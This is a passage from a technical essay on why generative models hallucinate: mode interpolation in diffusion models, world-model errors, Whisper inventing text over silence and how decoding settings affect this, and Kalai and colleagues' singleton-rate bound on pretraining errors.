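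Suppose each pixel in the two-pixel example can have any value from 0 to 10. The images that fit the data then run from (0, 10) to (10, 0). Even the safest answer, (5, 5), is off by 5 in each pixel if the true image is at either end. Measuring the left pixel separately would remove this limit, but a better network can't.

This is a worst-case result, like the diagonal proofs about language models, and it doesn't estimate how often real scans contain invented details. It also doesn't cover a method that returns a wide range of candidate images, the imaging counterpart of admitting uncertainty. Iagaru and colleagues caution that the spread among candidates is a reliable warning only if the candidates stay realistic.

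They also quote a clinical study of accelerated MRI scans reconstructed with Deep Resolve Boost. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts. In two patients, these artifacts could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations showed no lesions there. The quoted results don't separate errors in the null part from other artifacts, so the 84.8% is not a hallucination rate.

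### Extra fingers and the space between clusters

An image generator that works without a prompt has no measurements to respect, so only its training data can ground its output. Most current generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds noise to images in many small steps, and a network learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. The network's prediction amounts to an estimate of the score function,

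$$s(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

which gives, at each point *x*, the direction in which the probability of the data rises fastest.

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, studied outputs that the true distribution would almost never produce. Their simplest dataset had 50,000 numbers in three narrow clusters, or modes, centered on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They trained a diffusion model on these numbers and drew 100 million samples. Some fell between the clusters, where there was no training data. These samples became rarer when the researchers used more training data, used more denoising steps, or moved the third cluster from 3 to 4.

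A second dataset had 25 clusters in a square grid. The stray samples lay between the nearest neighboring clusters. When the researchers rotated the grid into a diamond, no stray samples appeared along the horizontal lines, where the clusters were now further apart. The researchers call this pattern mode interpolation.

The stray samples come from how the network approximates the score function. Halfway between the clusters at 1 and 2, the true score changes abruptly. At 1.49 it is about −189, which pushes a sample strongly toward 1, and at 1.51 it is about +189, which pushes it strongly toward 2. A neural network learns a smoother curve that pushes only weakly over a wider stretch in the middle, so some samples never reach either cluster. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's estimate with the true score, the stray samples disappeared, which is good evidence that the learned function,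 and not the sampling procedure alone, produced them.

Aithal and colleagues then trained a model on images that could each contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon, but never two of the same shape. About 5% of the generated images broke this rule. Here the interpolation seemed to happen inside the network. In a two-dimensional plot of its internal values, images with two squares lay between those with one square near the top and those with one near the bottom. This plot is weaker evidence than the test with the true score. Another model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, produced hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. Aithal and colleagues offer mode interpolation as a possible explanation, but they had no true score for hands, so they could not repeat the decisive test.

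The hallucinated samples left a detectable trace. At every denoising step, the network's output implies a guess at the finished image. For valid samples this guess settles down late in the process, but for hallucinated ones it keeps changing. Aithal and colleagues used the variance of these guesses as a filter:

| Dataset | Hallucinations removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three clusters | 95% | 98% |
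| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The test on hands used 88 valid images and 40 hallucinated ones. At these rates, the filter would reduce the share of hallucinations from 31% to about 10%. This result doesn't refute Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that a model can't detect its own interpolation, because their claim concerns language models. But it shows that interpolation can leave a usable signal in another kind of generative model.

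### Is smoothness the whole explanation?

Later work supports the link between smoothness and hallucination but leaves room for other causes. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, made the learned score smoother on purpose, either by restricting the network's weights or by giving it less data, and hallucinations increased both times. They also proved a lower bound on the probability density that a model assigns to a point at distance *δ* from the real data:

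$$p_\theta(x) \ge C \exp\left(-S\delta - \tfrac{L}{2}\delta^2\right)$$

*C* is the lowest density at the edge of the data, *S* is the score's largest magnitude, and *L* is the fastest rate at which the score changes. A smoother score has a smaller *L*, which raises the lower bound on density outside the data. The bound shrinks with distance, which is consistent with samples being rare in wide gaps. On images of hands, however, errors in the score explained less than half of the variation in hallucination (*R*² = 0.44). A training penalty against smoothness reduced hallucinations by at most about a quarter.

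Removing the smoothness entirely would create another problem, because a network with the ideal score for a finite training set would only reproduce its training images, as Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. The true score in the cluster experiment could yield new valid samples because it described the underlying distribution, but real photographs don't come with such a formula. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, shows mathematically how smoothing makes a model interpolate its training data, and treats this as a source of creativity. The same interpolation can produce a plausible new hand or a hand with six fingers.

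Kamb and Ganguli give a different explanation for wrong numbers of limbs. The networks they studied update each pixel using only a small neighborhood around it, so distant parts of an image develop independently. Each patch fits its neighbors, but the patches may not form a coherent whole. Their theory predicted individual outputs closely on four image collections, with a median *r*² of 0.94 to 0.96. It was less accurate, at about 0.77, for networks with attention, which can connect distant parts of an image.

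A network that can connect distant parts of an image won't necessarily do so. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, trained models on images of 16 parentheses in which opening and closing parentheses each occurred an even number of times. The models drew the symbols clearly, but half of the generated images broke the rule, as would be expected if the symbols were chosen at random. Any two symbols in the training images are statistically independent, so a network can detect the rule only by using all 16 together.

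In a second test, each image contained four digits, and the top two had to add up to the same total as the bottom two. This rule held in 20.6% of one network's images and about 90% of another's. But fewer than 0.5% of the images showed a valid combination that was absent from the training set, so the more successful network had mostly memorized its examples.

These results complicate the gap-filling account because the training data did contain a constraint. Every image obeyed the rule, but the networks failed to learn it. Similarly, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, trained models only on photographs of hands with exactly five fingers, and the models still generated hands with six. A defender of the account could reply that valid examples alone never establish that a sixth finger is forbidden. Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem about negative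 examples makes this reply reasonable, but accepting it means that the gap depends on how a network generalizes as well as on what its data contain.

Fu and colleagues also tested the decoding account by raising the number of denoising steps from 25 to 100. This reduced counting errors on simple synthetic images but often failed to do so on hands. A standard measure of image realism correlated only weakly with counting errors, so improving that score won't necessarily make the number of fingers right.

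Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, regard mode interpolation as a partial explanation of hallucinations and the root causes as an open question. They measured how many independent ways a generated image could change slightly and still be something the model would produce. Hallucinated hands could change in more ways than correct hands, including illogical ways such as gaining or losing fingers. On 128 generated hands, this measure detected hallucinations better than the variance filter.

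### Imagined futures in world models

A world model predicts what an agent, such as a robot or a game player, will observe after a given action. Planning software relies on these predictions, so an invented future can lead to a bad decision. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten.

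The model can fail at three stages. First, an encoder compresses each video frame into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the frame from it. Given an unfamiliar maze, they may place the player and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from the training data. Second, another network predicts the next code from the earlier codes and the chosen action. Its prediction may look plausible but hardly depend on the action. Third, the model chains many predictions, and the scene may drift into impossible events, such as a Pong ball that jumps back into play after a point.

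Hansen and Wang developed three warning signals that need no labels or extra training:

- how much the code for a predicted frame changes when the model decodes and re-encodes it
- how much a prediction shifts between denoising steps
- how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise

They divided each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes raise all three. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's correlation with the error in the predicted video had an absolute value of about 0.80. The signals scored 0.87 to 0.89 at detecting ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 at detecting diverging scenes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Motion alone scored 0.80 and 0.93, so the signals added much more for ignored actions than for diverging scenes.

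Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination in world models is mainly a problem of coverage, meaning how well the training data sample the possible situations and actions. The clearest evidence comes from the encoder and decoder, whose reconstruction quality was 38.3 decibels on familiar tasks and 17.3 on unseen ones, making the squared error roughly 120 times larger on unseen tasks. Coverage is distinct from quantity, however, and the number of training frames for a task predicted hallucination barely better than chance, with scores of 0.60 and 0.53.

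One remedy was to sample every task equally during training, because the 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest 0.7%. This improved the predicted video by 0.88 decibels on held-out sequences from familiar tasks. It didn't improve the reconstruction of unseen tasks, because rebalancing doesn't add situations that are missing from the data.

For those tasks, Hansen and Wang collected 50 new trajectories each, in several different ways. In the method they call curiosity, the software chose actions that it expected to cause hallucination. They then retrained the model and measured how well planning software performed with it, on a scale from 0 to 1:

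| Source of the new data | Performance on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| No new data | 0.276 |
| No actions | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

Choosing actions at random, without any planning, scored 0.118. Data collected through curiosity gave about 90% of the expert result without expert help, while data from idle or random behavior made the planner perform worse than it did with no new data. With random-action data, the predicted video was worse than a still copy of the last frame when the researchers retrained only the network that predicts the next code, but better than the still copy when they also retrained the encoder and decoder. The performance figures come from three episodes per task, and whether the results extend to larger models or real robots remains an open question.

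### Invention without exams or human raters

None of these systems learned from exam scores or from human raters who preferred confident answers, so invention doesn't require such incentives. Kalai and colleagues already accept this for errors that arise in pretraining. A defender of the incentive account might reply that any training objective is a kind of exam, which is a fair point for scans. In the two-pixel example, the squared error is 32 for the answer without a prior, (5, 5), and 8 for the guess, (7, 3), so training that minimizes squared error favors the guess.

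A missing constraint doesn't explain the hallucinations in the cluster experiment. The training objective favored a score function that would have left the gaps empty, but the network learned a smoother one, which caused the model to hallucinate. A missing constraint does explain the error in the two-pixel scan, but predicting a sixth finger or a false maze wall also requires knowing how a network generalizes between its training examples and how well those examples cover the situations in which it will be used.

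## Speech transcription during silence, and the role of decoding

In transcription software, as in medical scanner software, the input should determine the output. If a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty. Yet Whisper, a transcription model that OpenAI released in September 2022, often writes sentences that nobody spoke. In one clip the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but Whisper added a recipe with softened butter and a large mixing bowl.

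Whisper has an encoder, which converts up to 30 seconds of audio into an internal code, and a decoder, which uses this code and the tokens already written to compute probabilities for the next token. The decoding rule, which picks a token using those probabilities, is separate from the trained decoder, so engineers can change it without retraining anything. Recordings without speech are a good test of the decoding account because researchers can keep the model and the audio fixed, change the rule, and count the invented words.

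### Invented speech in interviews and earnings calls

The bread example comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 13,140 clips, each about a sentence long, from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran the clips through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May, then looked for transcripts that differed between the runs and contained more words than the speaker had said. After checking these by hand, they found invented phrases or sentences in 187 clips (1.4%).

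Those clips produced 312 hallucinated transcripts over the two runs, and Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of them harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19% of the 312, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and false authority, such as an invented web address, in 8%.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Speakers with aphasia pause more, and 41% of their audio contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. In a regression that included age, sex and other characteristics, invented text was also more likely in clips with a larger share of silence. But the link is weaker than the group averages suggest. Among speakers with aphasia, clips with invented text were 42.4% silent on average, compared with 40.6% for clips without it.

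Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions when they ran the 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen these clips because Whisper failed on them, which favored its competitors. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) later found the same problem in Nvidia's models. Annotators listened to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and marked invented text in the output of seven models, four from the Whisper family and three from Nvidia. Each model invented text in at least 21.4% of the clips, and the worst did so in 43.8%. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers picked clips on which the models disagreed most. On average, a model's ten most common invented phrases made up 55% of its inventions. All seven models invented thirteen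 of the same phrases, including "thank you" and "okay".

Newer systems still do this. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, reports that Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise, compared with 4.5% for a model trained to recognize uncertain signals.

### What a decoding rule can and cannot correct

Greedy decoding, temperature and nucleus sampling work on one token at a time. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus sampling to cut off the "unreliable tail", the many tokens that are each unlikely but together have a fair chance of being picked.

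Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each one, and retains those with the highest total probability. Suppose a text can begin with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4), and the best continuation has a probability of 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends with a text of probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A beam search that keeps both openings finds the text that starts with B, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

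Two examples show how much these rules can matter. In one, the model has learned a fact fairly well and gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and three wrong answers 0.1 each. In the other, it is asked for a person's birthday, which it never learned and can't work out from anything else, so it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates.

| Decoding rule | Errors on the known fact | Errors on the unknown birthday |
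|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 30% | 364 in 365 |
| Nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9 | 22% | 364 in 365 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 6% | 364 in 365 |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 364 in 365 |

If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and three wrong answers 0.1 each, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results. This raises the right answer's share to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 94%. If 365 dates are equally likely, squaring leaves them equal, and greedy decoding picks one of the tied dates. If the model gives a popular misconception 0.7 and the truth 0.1, sampling at a temperature of 1 is wrong 90% of the time and greedy decoding is always wrong.

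The birthday figures assume that the model has to name a date. Suppose it instead gives "I don't know" a probability of 5% and spreads the other 95% over the dates. The abstention is about 19 times as probable as any single date, but greedy decoding still names a date, because it chooses the opening word first and each month has a probability of at least 7%, compared with 5% for "I". A beam search that kept all thirteen openings would find the abstention. A better decoding rule can therefore produce "I don't know" if training has given that answer enough probability.

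### Whisper's safeguards

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), who introduced Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, added several safeguards to its decoding:

- **Beam search.** The software keeps five partial transcripts, because greedy decoding more often gets stuck repeating a phrase.
- **Temperature fallback.** The software starts at temperature 0. It tries again at 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.0 if the average log probability of the tokens falls below −1 (a typical token probability of about 37%) or if the text compresses by a factor of more than 2.4, which is a sign of repetition.
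- **No-speech threshold.** The decoder also assigns a probability to a special token that means "no speech". The software treats a segment as silent if this probability exceeds 0.6 and the average log probability is below −1.

On seven collections of long recordings, the average word error rate was 11.0% with greedy decoding alone and 10.0% with all the safeguards. Adding temperature fallback didn't change the average. Radford and colleagues didn't count invented text separately, but they acknowledged that Whisper still sometimes produced transcripts unrelated to the audio.

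Fallback reduces looping but can introduce other errors. Whisper's developers explained that output at a higher temperature is less likely to loop but also less likely to be correct. When the GDELT Project, which analyzes news broadcasts, turned fallback off, the transcripts came out the same on every run, but looping text replaced more than half of a broadcast. Fallback probably also explains why the invented text in Koenecke and colleagues' study changed between runs even though the temperature was set to 0.

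The scores that trigger these safeguards are poor at detecting inventions. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) trained a classifier on Whisper's average log probability, compression ratio and no-speech probability. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of inventions caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 23.6%. An invented "thank you for watching" is short, fluent and unrepetitive, so it can easily pass all three checks.

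Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper with greedy decoding at temperature 0 on 301,317 files without speech, and it wrote words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of these transcripts, which the researchers attribute to training on video subtitles. They also added noise before or after real speech and varied the number of beams in the search. The share of transcripts containing a loop or a known stock phrase rose from 19.5% with one beam to 28.2% with five. A wider search finds more probable text, which over noise was often a stock phrase.

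The no-speech threshold has a larger effect in some models. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, varied it for the medium-sized Whisper model:

| No-speech threshold | Speechless clips that produced text | Real speech rejected as silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 42.8% | 0.09% |
| 0.6 (default) | 29.5% | 0.14% |
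| 0.5 | 20.4% | 0.35% |
| 0.4 | 13.1% | 0.80% |

This tradeoff looks good for the audiobook recordings used as real speech, but a strict threshold would probably reject more speech from people who talk quietly or pause often. A stricter threshold also helped the larger model, large-v3, much less. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 reduced the average rate only from about 47% to 46%.

Removing silence with a separate voice detector before transcription was more effective. In Barański and colleagues' tests, a detector called SileroVAD cut detected hallucinations from 21.3% to 0.2%. But detectors also make mistakes, and a later version of SileroVAD classified only 61% of clips correctly on another collection of noises. A detector also doesn't change Whisper's probabilities, so its success doesn't show that the choice of tokens caused the hallucinations.

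### Attention heads and missing examples of silence

In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) looked for the fault inside large-v3. The model produced some output for 99.97% of 8,732 clips of city noise. This figure includes stray punctuation, which is one reason it is so much higher than Barański and colleagues' 40.3%. The researchers then disabled the decoder's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier information the model uses at each step. Each layer has 20 heads, numbered 0 to 19.

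Disabling heads 1, 6 and 11 together cut the rate to 24.10%, so Wang and colleagues attribute over 75% of the hallucinations to "only 3 of the 20 heads". But they used the same three head numbers in every one of large-v3's 32 decoder layers, for a total of 96 heads, so the fault is less localized than this description makes it sound. The effects aren't additive either, since disabling heads 1 and 11 together left more hallucinations than disabling head 1 alone.

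Wang and colleagues then retrained just these heads on 105 hours of audio without speech, with empty transcripts as the correct answers. The hallucination rate fell to 15.51%, while the word error rate on clear audiobook speech rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%. Retraining the whole decoder in the same way reduced hallucinations to 0.01%, but the word error rate rose to 100%.

Other researchers have reduced inventions without retraining Whisper. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared the decoder's internal values for speechless clips that triggered text with those for clips that Whisper correctly rejected. They then removed the main directions in which the two sets differed whenever the no-speech probability reached a low threshold. In large-v3 the average rate of invented text fell from about 47% to 4.1%, but the method also rejected 1.4% to 2.9% of real speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection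 and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar signal in the encoder. Adjusting it cut large-v3's rate from 86.88% to 27.33%. The model's internal state therefore contains information about the absence of speech that its normal output doesn't reflect.

Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, argues that the fix has to come from training. With greedy decoding and no fallback, Whisper large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone and 97.0% of 600 music clips. Zolkepli points out that speech datasets usually leave out audio without a voice, so they give models almost no training examples whose correct transcript is empty.

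Adding only speechless examples can make a model miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper, whose training included noise, wrote words for 16.7% of the silent clips but recovered only 41.1% of the phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Its specialization in Malay may explain part of this loss, because the phrases came from 83 languages. Zolkepli's own experiment avoids this problem by comparing 33 pairs of retrained models. Both models in each pair learned from speechless audio, but one also learned from correctly transcribed synthetic recordings of the stock phrases. The recordings reduced invented words on real voice-free audio in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32.

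The best model wrote words for one of the 42 silent clips (2.4%) and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. On real voice-free recordings, it still wrote words 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9%. But the result counts against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that training can't teach a model when to abstain. The retrained model wrote less when nobody spoke and more when somebody did, so it hadn't simply become less likely to produce text.

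### Early errors that later text defends

The best case for the decoding account concerns longer answers, where an early mistake becomes part of the text that the model continues. For example, a model that begins by answering that 97 is not a prime number must invent factors to justify the answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then a false justification. When the researchers asked about the false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%, so a lack of knowledge can't fully explain these errors.

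An early remedy was factual-nucleus sampling, from *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022). It narrows the nucleus as a sentence proceeds and widens it again at the start of the next, on the theory that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. The method made text more factual but less varied.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how much one fabrication raises the chance of another. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, compared with 1.71 times in the model with 8 billion parameters. To account for some topics being harder than others, Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained.

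Chakrabarti then tried to reduce these errors by changing the choice of tokens with help from a stronger model. For a candidate token *x*, let *δ*(*x*) be the difference between the log probabilities that the two models assign to it. Averaged over the tokens the smaller model might produce, the squared difference splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\delta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

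The first term reflects the average difference between the models, and the second reflects how much that difference varies from token to token. Where the models disagreed strongly, Chakrabarti adjusted the smaller model's probabilities to reduce the variance while keeping the average difference the same. Across six models from three families, this removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer.

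These large gains show that the smaller models often had better tokens available, because the adjustment can only reweight tokens that already have some probability. But the adjustment uses the stronger model's evaluation of every candidate, so the experiment added information as well as changing the decoding rule. By Chakrabarti's derivation, the variance can't be determined from the smaller model's probabilities, so no setting of temperature or nucleus size could reproduce the adjustment.

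The paper's opening claim that "bigger language models are less reliable" also needs qualification. On a test of generated biographies, the 32-billion-parameter model deteriorated more over the course of an answer than the smallest model, but it was more accurate throughout. Its estimated share of unsupported claims rose from 13.8% at the start to about 45% at the end, while the smallest model's rose from 97% to about 99%.

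### What repeated sampling reveals

Random sampling causes some errors, but it can also expose a gap in a model's knowledge. If a model doesn't know a birthday, asking ten times will usually produce about ten different dates. Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a widely used measure, semantic entropy, in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. The software samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

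$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\log P(c)$$

Here *P*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. Grouping is necessary because different strings of tokens can express the same meaning, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains. With natural logarithms, ten different dates give a score of 2.30. If seven answers agree and the other three each give a different date, the score is 0.94. If all ten agree, it is zero.

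A model that gives the same wrong answer every time therefore looks certain. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a greedy answer and 15 random samples for each question, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 at separating varying errors from correct answers, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. Scores below 0.5 mean these errors looked more certain than the correct answers. Varying errors became rarer in larger models, while self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly.

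A different model can sometimes catch errors that repeated sampling misses. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

Snowballing weakens the signal further. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for follow-on fabrications than for the first in a series, presumably because the earlier text had narrowed the possible continuations. Koenecke and colleagues looked for transcripts that changed between runs, so they would also have missed any fabrication that Whisper repeated exactly, such as "thanks for watching". Their 1.4% estimate is therefore probably too low.

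### Which errors decoding causes

Decoding caused an error if the model gave the right answer the highest probability but random sampling picked another. Greedy decoding would have prevented that error. Decoding also contributes to repetition loops and to false claims that the model generates to stay consistent with an unlucky early token.

When no answer is clearly more probable than the rest, as with the unknown birthday, the decoding rule only determines which false date appears. When a false answer is the most probable, greedy decoding reliably produces it and sampling occasionally avoids it. Most of Whisper's stock phrases seem to be errors of this second kind, since they appear under greedy decoding and become more common with a wider beam search.

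These phrases also show that the training data can lack a constraint even when the input determines the answer. The correct transcript of silent audio is empty, but Whisper's training data had too few examples of silence paired with an empty transcript.

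## An unknown birthday: pretraining statistics and calibration

An obscure person's birthday is a simpler gap than silent audio, because nothing in the input determines it and no rule can produce it. On May 11, 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday. They requested a day and month only if the model knew the answer. In three attempts the model gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but the correct date is in the autumn.

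DeepSeek-V3 had already gone through post-training, which should have taught it to abstain. The reason it guessed anyway has to do with rewards and tests, which Kalai and colleagues treat separately from pretraining. For pretraining, they give a theorem about why a base model tends to produce a false date when its training text lacks the true one. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, contains a revised version of the theorem.

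### From judging statements to generating them

To write a true statement, a model must in effect reject all the false ones it could have written. Kalai and colleagues make this idea precise by using the model to classify statements as valid or invalid. They then show that its classification errors put a lower limit on the errors it makes when generating text.

Let *X* be a finite set of plausible strings, such as every statement that gives somebody a birthday. Each string belongs either to *V*, the set of valid strings, or to *E*, the set of errors, with sizes |*V*| and |*E*|. The training text comes from a distribution *p*, which Kalai and colleagues assume to be free of errors, so *p*(*E*) = 0. The model learns a distribution *p̂* from a finite sample of that text. Its error rate, err, is *p̂*(*E*), the probability that it generates a string in *E*.

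The judging task is called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test strings come from *p* and are valid, and the other half come from *E*, with every error equally likely. The judge accepts a string *x* if *p̂*(*x*) is greater than 1/|*E*|, the probability each error would have if the model spread all its output evenly over the errors. The share of test strings it misjudges is err_iiv. Corollary 1 relates the two error rates:

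$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

Here *A* is the set of all strings above the threshold. The last term, *δ*, is the difference between how often the model generates strings in *A* and how often they occur in the training distribution. The proof has three steps:

1. Consider the errors that the judge wrongly accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|. These strings therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
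2. Consider the valid strings that the judge wrongly rejects. If *B* is the set of strings at or below the threshold, they make up *p*(*B*)/2 of the test. The model gives *B* a total probability of at least *p*(*B*) − *δ*. Valid strings can take up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, because there are at most |*V*| of them and none exceeds 1/|*E*|. The rest must go to errors.
3. Adding the two contributions gives the bound.

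Suppose the training distribution always gives a certain person's correct birthday, but the model's sample happened not to include it. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The table applies the bound to four possible models:

| Model's response | err_iiv | *δ* | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 365 dates equally often | 0.5 | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
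| Always the right date, by luck | 0 | 0 | None | 0% |
| Always "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | None | 0% |
| Always January 1, which is wrong | 0.5 | 1 | None | 100% |

The model that spreads its guesses evenly has no mismatch (*δ* = 0) but is almost always wrong. The model that abstains avoids errors only because it departs from the training distribution, which contains no abstentions about this person. But the model in the last row has the same *δ* as the abstaining model and is always wrong, so a mismatch makes it possible to avoid hallucination but does not guarantee it.

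### Estimating how many facts are missing

To apply the bound to a whole training set, we need to know how many birthdays it lacks. Alan Turing devised an estimate for problems of this kind, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a corpus contains ten statements of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for two obscure people. If we remove one statement at random, the other nine will lack that birthday only when the removed statement was a singleton, a fact that appears exactly once. Two of the ten statements are singletons, so the chance is 20%. By the same reasoning, the next statement from the same source has roughly a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the corpus doesn't contain. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

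The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training statements, *N*. It differs from the share of people who appear once, which is half in this example. The theory doesn't predict that a model will get the singletons themselves wrong. Even if a model memorized every one of them, their number would still indicate how many other birthdays are missing from the sample.

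Theorem 2 (Theorem 3 in the *Nature* version) combines this estimate with the judging argument. It assumes that each person's birthday is random and independent of everyone else's. Training can't depend on a date that isn't in the data, so one can imagine somebody drawing that date after the training has finished. The judge then does no better than chance on the missing birthdays and misjudges half of them on average. Doubling this, as in Corollary 1, gives an error rate close to the missing mass. With a probability of at least 99%,

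$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where *E_c* is the set of wrong answers to question *c*. For birthdays, the second term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The third term allows for chance variation in the sample and shrinks as the sample grows. With a singleton rate of 20%, the bound works out as follows:

| Training statements | Deduction for chance variation | Errors are at least |
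|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% − *δ* |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% − *δ* |
| Unlimited | 0 | 19.5% − *δ* |

Kalai and colleagues summarize the theorem as follows: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That figure is the large-sample limit with *δ* set to zero, rounded up by half a percentage point. With fewer than about 330,000 statements, the bound is negative, so it gives no information.

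The bound is nearly as high as it could be. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes an algorithm that memorizes every birthday it has seen and picks a random date for the others. Its *δ* is zero, and with 100 million statements it errs at most 20.1% of the time.

The same algorithm shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 10% of the texts about people's birthdays say the date is unknown. When asked for a birthday that wasn't in its training text, the algorithm abstains 10% of the time and invents a date the other 90%. Its abstention rate reflects how often the writers didn't know a birthday, not whether the training text included the one it was asked for.

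The theorem also assumes that people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. The model would make far fewer errors on questions about celebrities and far more on questions about private individuals. *Innovation* separates the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from the claim that its hallucination rate roughly equals the missing mass. The 20% figure depends on the second claim, which is much stronger.

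### Why pretraining keeps the mismatch small

The bound has little force if *δ* is large, but pretraining tends to make *δ* small. Suppose a model gives 60% of its probability to strings above the threshold, while these strings make up only 50% of the training distribution. Now multiply the model's probabilities for those strings by a factor *s*, and rescale everything so that the total is still 1. The cross-entropy loss changes by

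$$-p(A)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr)$$

At *s* = 1, the slope of this expression is *p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*) = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so making *s* slightly smaller would reduce the loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, so if the network can represent this simple rescaling, it should end up with a *δ* near zero.

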